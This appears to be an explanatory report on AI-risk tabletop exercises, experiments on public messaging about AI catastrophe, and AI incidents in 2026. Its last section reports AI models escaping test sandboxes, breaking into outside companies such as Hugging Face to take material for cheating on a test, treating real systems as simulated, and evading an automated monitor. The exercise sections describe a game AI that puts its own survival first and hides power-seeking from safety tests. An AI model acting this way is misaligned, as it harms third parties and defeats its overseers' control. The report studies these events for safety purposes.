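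In each turn, a team decides which AI research to pursue and chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything and can be secret. The facilitator works out the consequences. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies nearly always raced each other when their research was public. Teams stole each other's secrets, and the team in second place sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and in those that did, someone often broke it.

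In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals, a pattern that resembles complacency. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that real governments might do the same and return to AI safety only after a warning shot, a limited real incident that shows a larger danger. But the players had a few turns to fill, so the games raise this possibility without showing that it is likely.

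These lessons come from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. To limit bias, each separately listed answers to three questions, and a fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the session in which they combined the lists. However, the facilitators had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had been sharing lessons with each other for years. The paper acknowledges most of these limitations.

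Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how the game affected its players, but they promised that evaluation in future work. On its *Intelligence Rising* page, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk describes surveys of participants before and after the game and promises publications "shortly". As of December 2026, no results appear to have come out. They would be some of the most useful evidence on any AI exercise, even if they covered only knowledge and opinions.

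The best-documented change is in the facilitators, who had each run between 15 and 20 games. In a preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), they write that uncertainty about AI had become "more visceral" to them and that they swung between pessimism and optimism about the outcome. They also came to think that policymakers need proposals that can work in very different futures. These responses show neither fatalism nor complacency, but people who design such a game are not typical players.

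### Playing the AI

In a third kind of exercise, someone plays the AI. The exercise is based on AI 2027, a published forecast in which AI systems help build better AI systems and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played it with about a dozen people. One played the US president, another a chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covered a few months. AI progress followed the forecast, even if players disagreed with it.

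Adler, who played the AI, began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if the two conflicted. Adler also noted that a person can't plan as well as a superintelligence. Players therefore can't portray the AI, the most important character in the story, as accurately as they can the other characters.

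Another player played two versions, with opposite results. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence than the United States, and could not persuade even a trading partner such as Brazil to support its proposal.

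The comparison suggests that a cautious government also needs enough leverage to make others slow down. But each version was played only once, so chance could explain the difference. The AI player had drawn the AI's goals at random from a range of possibilities, and another person involved thought that China could have bargained harder. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China very little time.

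The second game also included a missed warning. The American companies' safety tests had not revealed that the AI was seeking power, because they mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. A player who remembers that might look for subtler signs in a real model. The game cannot show whether real tests have this weakness.

### What companies rehearse

AI companies also run exercises, but the public knows little about them. In June 2024, US officials, AI developers and security companies held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants said they would need a different plan for such an attack than for an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

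Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on October 9 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterm elections (which happened) and would move fast to shut AI down. But they expected a shutdown to be difficult, because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and people have already downloaded many capable models.

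The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives want to influence the laws politicians will seek after a disaster. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable" but help it prepare. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi writes that many leading AI researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable. That belief would not be fatalism if they still thought they could limit the damage. It is more worrying if a company puts its effort into managing the reaction instead of reducing the risk. Curi's report does not show that any company has done this, and companies may well run technical drills that they don't publicise.

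As the tsunami drills suggested, people tend to get better at the particular thing they practise. A company that rehearses meetings with Congress may give better advice after a disaster, but there is no reason to expect it to notice a dangerous AI agent sooner.

### A climate game with before-and-after surveys

The closest comparison with measured results is a role-playing game about climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Players represent countries at the UN climate talks and decide how to spend their budgets. A computer model then calculates how their decisions affect the climate over the next five years. After five rounds, which take them to 2043, small groups make up stories about people living in 2118.

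The game's designers ran it for 84 people in 2018 and 2019, mostly scientists and staff of campaigning and other non-governmental organisations. Half of the players completed surveys both before and after the game. Their average concern about tipping points rose from 4.46 to 4.62 on a 5-point scale, their rating of how serious the risks were rose from 4.50 to 4.55, and their sense of being personally at risk rose from 3.51 to 3.61. None of these changes was statistically significant.

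In the discussions afterwards, however, most of the players who spoke said the game had made them more concerned, and some began to think about what would happen to their own children and towns. The designers suggest that the surveys did not show this because 85% of respondents were already very or extremely concerned beforehand, which left little room for their ratings to rise. That is plausible, but the people who spoke were not always those who completed both surveys, and players whom the game had moved were probably keener to speak. A discussion led by the game's designers also encourages polite answers. If the only evidence had been notes of the discussion, as in RAND's exercises, the game would have looked like a clear success.

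The survey did find some reliable changes, which matched what had happened in the game. The game treated the loss of coral reefs as already under way, and the organisers had told players that scientists believed this. Players' rating of its likelihood rose from 5.50 to 6.41 on a 7-point scale. Arctic summer sea ice collapsed in only three of the workshops, and the rating for that collapse fell from 5.47 to 4.91. The northern forests never reached their tipping point before the game ended, and players afterwards expected the effects of that change to come later than they had expected before the game.

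The designers had wanted to make tipping points feel closer, so the results for ice and forests went against their aims. The study had no comparison group and used about ten questions, so some of the changes may be due to chance. But the pattern suggests that players treated events in the game as evidence about the world, even when those events depended on a random draw or on the year the game stopped. An AI exercise might similarly leave players more relaxed if the dice produced a friendly AI.

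| Exercise | Games reported | Players | What the organisers or players recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | Notes on issues, capabilities and plans |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Unclear | Discussion and recommendations |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | Discussion and priorities |
| European exercises | 3 | 15 to 20 in each | Discussion and priorities |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Usually 8 to 12 in each | Facilitators' recollections; player surveys unpublished |
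| AI 2027 exercise | 3 | About 12 in one game | Two players' personal accounts |
| Company exercises | Unclear | Unclear | Nothing public |
| Climate game | 7 | 84 | Surveys before and after from 42 players, and discussion |

### Designers, volunteers and vivid stories

Critics can argue that the designers of such games get their own assumptions back as findings, and this objection partly applies to Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. They then report that companies outpaced governments in most games and treat this as a lesson for policymakers. The players could have acted early but mostly didn't, so the result was not entirely built in. But how far the governments fell behind depended on how fast the designers had made the technology advance.

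The results of an exercise also reflect the players' own assumptions. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and the Chinese company often acted as one team, although the rules kept them separate. This shows how the players, most of them in Britain or the United States, expected China to behave, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would behave.

The players are also largely people who already take AI seriously. RAND looked first for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then added others who had shown an interest in it or were recommended. Intelligence Rising spread by word of mouth, and at least 39 of its 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training for such work. Five of the games took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. So the official most likely to dismiss the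 report about the water plants may never have attended an exercise.

A vivid story might also draw attention away from other dangers. The US government once based its list of necessary emergency capabilities on 15 planning scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of them were about terrorism, which skewed the list. None of the AI exercises tested whether players became less alert to dangers outside the story. RAND's use of several scenarios helps only if the same officials play more than one, or if someone combines the results.

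Defenders reply that exercises are meant to find gaps, not to make forecasts. Smith and colleagues describe games as a way to explore a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. Even an unlikely scenario can reveal that two departments both think they are in charge.

This is a good reply when players know about the gap first-hand. An official can reliably say whether a department has a list of vulnerable water plants, but knows no more than anyone else about how a rogue AI agent would behave, so the reply is weaker for findings about AI behavior. Accepting the reply also means accepting that the exercise may not have prepared the people who took part, and that they may only have helped RAND list gaps.

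The lists grow quickly because each new scenario adds more. Robot Insurgency alone listed seven capabilities and five plans. No government can afford everything players would like to have in an imaginary crisis, and the exercises provide no good way to choose.

### Rating capabilities across many scenarios

To choose scenarios, Mengesha and colleagues propose building a library with four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they pick three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations, and look for a scenario to fit each combination. For cyberattacks, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether a human approved the final action. They aim for variety and ignore likelihood because experts disagree so widely about the future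 of AI.

In this method, a capability is an action a government can apply to a particular target, such as containing an AI model already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

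A government can apply any rule to the completed ratings. A cautious government might use what Mengesha and colleagues call the no-regret rule, counting the scenarios in which a capability applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness, and scores no more than 2 for side effects. Under a stricter rule, it would count only the scenarios in which the capability scores 3 for effectiveness, meaning it would change the course of the crisis.

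The two rules can produce very different results. In the team's pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules, including no-regret, since good coordination would help in nearly every crisis. But it would rarely end one, so under the stricter rule mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

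The pilot also suggests that a partial set of capabilities may not be enough. Raters assessed 13 capabilities and, in some loss-of-control scenarios, judged 12 of them indispensable, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail. They thought nearly all 13 would need preparation before the crisis. Hurricane Pam's rescue plan had the same problem, because it worked only until people needed buses.

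Mengesha and colleagues stress that these numbers are illustrative. They did the rating themselves and covered 13 of their 65 capabilities, each no more than twice. A fuller version would still depend on which scenarios they chose and on guesses about actions no government has tried. But the method makes those choices easier to see and challenge, which is better than basing priorities on one memorable story.

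Exercises could be most useful for testing whether officials can use a capability under pressure, which high ratings would not show. RAND has suggested repeating Robot Insurgency with players who can trace the attack quickly. It could give this ability to a random half of the groups, and sometimes make the culprit a criminal gang or a botched software update instead of a rogue AI. RAND could then compare how often groups with and without the ability identified the right cause, and how often they mistakenly recommended confronting China.

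## AI catastrophe messages to the public

AI exercises reach a few dozen officials and researchers at a time, while far more people read or hear about AI catastrophe in headlines, articles and public talks. These messages are also easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to read different versions. They have done this several times since 2023, but they usually ask for opinions within minutes. No experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to a later, real warning about AI.

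### Whether catastrophe headlines distract people

*Big bang, low bar* recounts a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that someone who fears extinction will care less about a biased hiring program.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short lead text. The first group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, the second's covered present threats such as discrimination and misinformation (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than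 Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*), and the third's covered AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correction for the large number of tests, and a dash means the experiment did not use that rating.

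| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would be serious (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the −0.42 result fits the claim that catastrophe stories distract people. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. People considered present harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

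The rise in both kinds of worry resembles what happened in Norwich, where a film about a sudden ice age made viewers more concerned about radioactive waste. The headlines may have lowered people's threshold for believing that AI is dangerous in any way. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask participants to judge a harmless AI system, so their results don't show whether anyone got better at telling dangerous systems from safe ones.

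This is good evidence that individual readers can worry about more than one kind of AI risk. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a survey participant can rate every risk highly, while a parliamentary committee has to choose which hearing to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

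Some critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction.

### Victims, fear and hope

People may respond more to one victim than to a large number. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward tested this. Ward's team used the June 2023 version of ChatGPT to draft short stories about facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another with statistics on the scale of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated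 their concern about AI risks before and after.

Every story raised concern, and the versions with an individual victim raised it significantly more. Readers also found these versions more vivid, and that vividness statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The most compelling of the four stories was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that described a hypothetical future instead of a reported event. A writer can apparently make an unprecedented danger feel real by showing what it does to one person. But vividness is not evidence that a danger is likely, and Ward's team acknowledge that vivid storytelling can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power.

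The effect of a message's tone is more complicated. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports on Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, which copied its questions from 2023 opinion polls. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

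The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, increasing the share of people who rated the risk from AI as extremely high from 2% to 9%. The mixed article raised it the second most. Readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were not significant, so the results don't show that hope works better than fear. Readers were more likely to support regulation if they felt more afraid or thought regulation would be effective. The hopeful article did well partly because it strengthened readers' belief that regulation would be effective. This fits Witte's emphasis on efficacy, although the action was one for the government to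 take, not the reader.

The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses and says it is hard to draw solid recommendations from the study alone.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little effect. Between January and May 2026, the researchers also gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles, one of which warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 readers who passed a comprehension test came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works. It was unclear whether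 they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, which is closer to what most people mean by an AI catastrophe.

The change in participants' view of society is the more trustworthy result, because they answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues used different questions each time, always in the same order. If the later questions invited more doubt, confidence would have fallen even among people who had read nothing.

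Two other papers suggest that a message can change how people feel about a risk without reliably changing their attitudes or behaviour. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write a personal story about a distant policy risk. This made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's account did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. But attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations when the subject was satellite cybersecurity and by only 0.16 when it was science funding. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters about climate change, which increased readers' empathy but did not consistently change their behaviour.

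### An evening at Harvard

A talk gives people more time with an argument than a headline does. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what attendees thought before and after.

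About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

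| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have been easier to persuade, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The fall among experts comes from two people. The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%, but this does not show that their estimates became more accurate.

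The event is best treated as a test of persuasion on people who had chosen to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The event had no control group, such as an audience that heard an equally good speaker argue that the risk is small. If newcomers had moved just as far the other way after such a talk, the Harvard result would mainly show that people tend to agree with whoever they have just heard. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous.

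A pilot by Noah Wilson has a similar weakness, because it asked people whether material on catastrophic AI risks had changed their minds, which makes it easy to guess the answer the researcher hopes for. After about three minutes with the material, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

### Fear and fatalism

Raising concern could do more harm than good if frightening messages make people give up. The largest body of evidence on this comes from other subjects. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 groups of people, 27,372 in all. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which means the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison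 group.

Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they assured people that the recommended action worked or that they could take it, and 0.21 when they did not. Messages without such assurances still worked on average, although Witte's model and similar theories had suggested they would fail or even backfire. Adding fear to an already moderately frightening message made no clear difference, though only 21 comparisons tested this. Frightening messages also worked better when they asked people to do something once, such as getting vaccinated, than when they asked for something people had to keep doing.

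Tannenbaum and colleagues report finding no circumstances in which frightening messages backfire on average, though some individual studies did find negative effects. The lowest average effect was −0.11, for messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a small benefit.

Critics still argue that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* explains. There is also less evidence about behaviour than the averages suggest. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured what people did. In that study, adding a frightening message did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

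This evidence may not apply to AI. About four fifths of the groups that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed received messages about health, where the reader can usually do something direct, like stop smoking. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone can write to a politician, but has little reason to be sure it will help.

None of the AI experiments asked people directly whether they felt that nothing they did would matter, but two measured something close to it. Roniger's hopeful article strengthened the belief that regulation would work, and Hou's readers lost some confidence in safety testing. That loss might be early fatalism or a reasonable judgement of the tests' quality. After *The Day After*, American viewers became less confident of preventing a nuclear war but said they would do more about it, so losing confidence does not always lead to giving up.

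Polls about AI doom also leave unclear how catastrophe messages affect the public. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a YouGov survey from October 2025. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which most people disagreed with extreme negative views of AI. The two headlines are compatible, because someone can think AI might destroy humanity eventually without living in fear of it. Hedrih also reports that lonelier and more neurotic people had more negative views of AI, so if people who read about AI doom are gloomier, researchers cannot assume that the reading caused it.

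The public's wish for regulation is probably the best evidence against widespread fatalism, because people who believed nothing could help would have little reason to ask for more of it. In a survey of 1,330 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one, but 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it.

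### The case against talking about extinction

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation, thinks campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They point out that prominent extinction warnings did little to increase Google searches for "AI regulation", which rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

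In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the ones in each set that were most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

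This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them well but cannot show how effective any of them would be. Even the top-ranked message might persuade few people. People were also predicting their own behaviour. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, which is a problem for a campaign about jobs.

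The explanation about death is the weakest of the three. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same theory about reminders of death and found support for none. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did moderately well in Seismic's own test, and Seismic's best example of a story that moved the public is about a death. Trippenbach and colleagues concede they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological effects apply to messages about AI.

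The explanation about personal experience has more support, since Ward's stories about individual victims raised more concern than statistics did. But Ward's nerve-agent story suggests that the problem lies partly in how people write about catastrophe, not only in the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues tested only three short messages about extinction before concluding that the theme matters more than its presentation.

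Later polling fits the view that everyday concerns drive opinion about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. But polls cannot show which messages changed people's minds, or whether any did, because people may have been reacting to what they saw AI doing at work.

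The midterm elections of November 2026 cannot settle the question either. Candidates tend to campaign on subjects voters already care about, so even if they focused on jobs and children, that would not show that warnings about extinction would have failed.

Even if Seismic is right about mobilising voters, preparing people for a warning is a different task. Someone who joins a campaign about chatbots and children has practised noticing only one kind of harm. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws resulting from such campaigns, such as mandatory testing before release, would also catch catastrophic risks, but they admit that a campaign could achieve nothing beyond something like parental controls.

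### Stories as evidence

Yudkowsky argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people treat films about AI as if they were past cases to learn from. Nobody would cite *The Terminator* as proof, but it still leads people to start discussions of AI with whether robots will rebel instead of what is known about AI. An author chooses the events in a story, so however vivid they are, they carry no information about how often such things happen.

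Scholars and other experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that the dominant stories about AI come from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. A small experiment suggests that stories can easily affect people's judgements. For *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people from an online chat group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Imagining this may have raised their estimates, although it gave them no new information about either country. The sample was so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

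AI 2027, the forecast behind the exercise that Steven Adler played, is a harder case because it is both a story and an argument. It follows a fictional AI company month by month and comes with supporting forecasts on topics such as computing power and the speed of AI research. Its defenders say that this makes its assumptions checkable. A critic can dispute a specific step, which is impossible with *The Terminator* and difficult with a vague warning that AI could be dangerous. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, says its top priority is to be correct and its second is to write engagingly for a wide audience.

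This is a good reason to publish the scenario, but not to believe it. If a story depends on ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Each added detail gives critics something to check and lowers that chance further, but it also makes the story easier to picture. Carroll's experiment with imagined election results suggests that readers think a story is more likely once they have pictured it.

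Trippenbach and colleagues expect the opposite problem with AI 2027. They think the public has little feel for exponential growth and will therefore dismiss the scenario as unrealistic. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction on readers of AI 2027. The nearest evidence comes from UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, which describes an experiment in which researchers told some Americans that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. These participants predicted somewhat earlier automation, but their policy preferences hardly changed. Predicting that AI will arrive soon may therefore sway the public less than forecasters hope.

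Putting a date in a scenario's title can damage its writers' credibility. The AI 2027 team later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year in its forecast, and that its median estimates were later. If 2027 has a 20% chance and each of the following years a little less, 2027 is the best single guess, but the event will probably happen later. Many readers will remember only the year in the title. The story's most dramatic events are still about a year away, so it is too early to say whether it has failed. But if 2028 arrives without superhuman AI, readers who took the title as a promise may treat the team's next warning as another false alarm.

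They might also extend that distrust to warnings that do not depend on the forecast. An AI agent does not have to be superhuman to interfere with a water plant. The official with the report about the pumps could reasonably use AI 2027 for ideas about what to check, such as whether an agent has copied itself to another machine, but the evidence that matters is in the plant's records.

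## Responses to the AI incidents of 2026

Researchers who test messages about AI catastrophe usually can't check whether the messages prepare people for a real warning, because none follows. Several real warnings came in 2026, when AI systems from four American companies broke into the computers of outside organisations during tests. Many of the people who had to respond had spent years reading and arguing about AI that escapes human control. The incidents were a first, unplanned test of whether that sort of rehearsal helps, with no comparison group.

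### From January to September

The most serious case involved OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July it was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material that would help them cheat on the test. They broke in and took some. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, says the immediate consequences were limited but that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

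OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It searched about 141,000 transcripts and announced on July 30 that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, which the first search had missed. Meta reported a break-in by one of its models on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May.

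| Whose model | When it happened | How it reached the internet | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Got past the controls | July 16 (attack), July 21 (culprit) |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Mistake in an outside firm's test | July 30 and September |
| Anthropic, in a UK government test | Unclear | Testers allowed it | August 4 |
| Meta | Unclear | Mistake in an outside firm's test | August 5 |
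| Google | May | Mistake in an outside firm's test | September |

### Taking the real world for an exercise

Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the connection was open. In July the company thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models kept describing the real internet as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, after a longer analysis, it withdrew that judgement and concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

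The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. When researchers replayed the run with stronger hints that it was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

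People make a similar mistake when they expect a drill, and on September 11 the air defence staff avoided it by asking whether the event was real. One of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, given the transcript to check, accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real and would have missed the incident. A human supervisor who read the same reasoning might have accepted it too, although the behaviour of AI models is not evidence about human psychology. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give models instructions, such as not to use the internet, instead of telling the models that they have no internet access. An instruction still applies if the test turns out to be real.

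### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the fullest record of people missing a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI discovered the full extent of the problem only after a security alert on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting and a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

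In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks in exasperation whether anyone at OpenAI had read any science fiction. Many of them presumably had, but people do not learn whom to tell about a warning sign from a film about an escaping AI. Someone noticed the early signs, but the information did not reach the people who decided whether to restart the tests. The failure looks much like the one in Kamaishi, where nobody followed up an official's email about the disaster prevention centre.

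Familiarity may also have made the signs seem less alarming. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that the incident felt like a big warning shot from outside the company, but that related incidents had been happening inside it "for a while". If the earlier escapes ended without harm, staff could have come to see them as routine faults to patch, as people do with near misses, though this is a guess based on one remark. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its automated checks had flagged flawed training tasks and that human reviewers had dismissed some of the flags as false alarms.

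Hugging Face noticed the attack itself and reported it to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that the company described the attack as matching a scenario the industry had been anticipating. This is the closest 2026 comes to evidence that imagining an AI attack helps people recognise one, but it is weak, because the company made the comparison afterwards and did not claim that anticipating an attack helped it find the intruder sooner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

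Hugging Face also ran into a problem that a practical drill could have exposed. Safety restrictions on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic prevented it from using them to analyse the attack, so it had to find another model during the crisis. The official with the report about the water plants would do well to check in advance which tools will still work in a crisis.

### Statements and actions

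On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signers, and Willison (2026) puts the number of signers at 1,324 a few days later. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the tools ready for later use and were not asking for an immediate slowdown.

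The signers thought competition made it impossible for any company to slow down alone. That belief could lead to fatalism, but they asked for a collective solution. Viewers of *The Day After* had shown a similar mix of lost confidence and readiness to act.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman also said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Such statements appear sincere, but making them requires little sacrifice.

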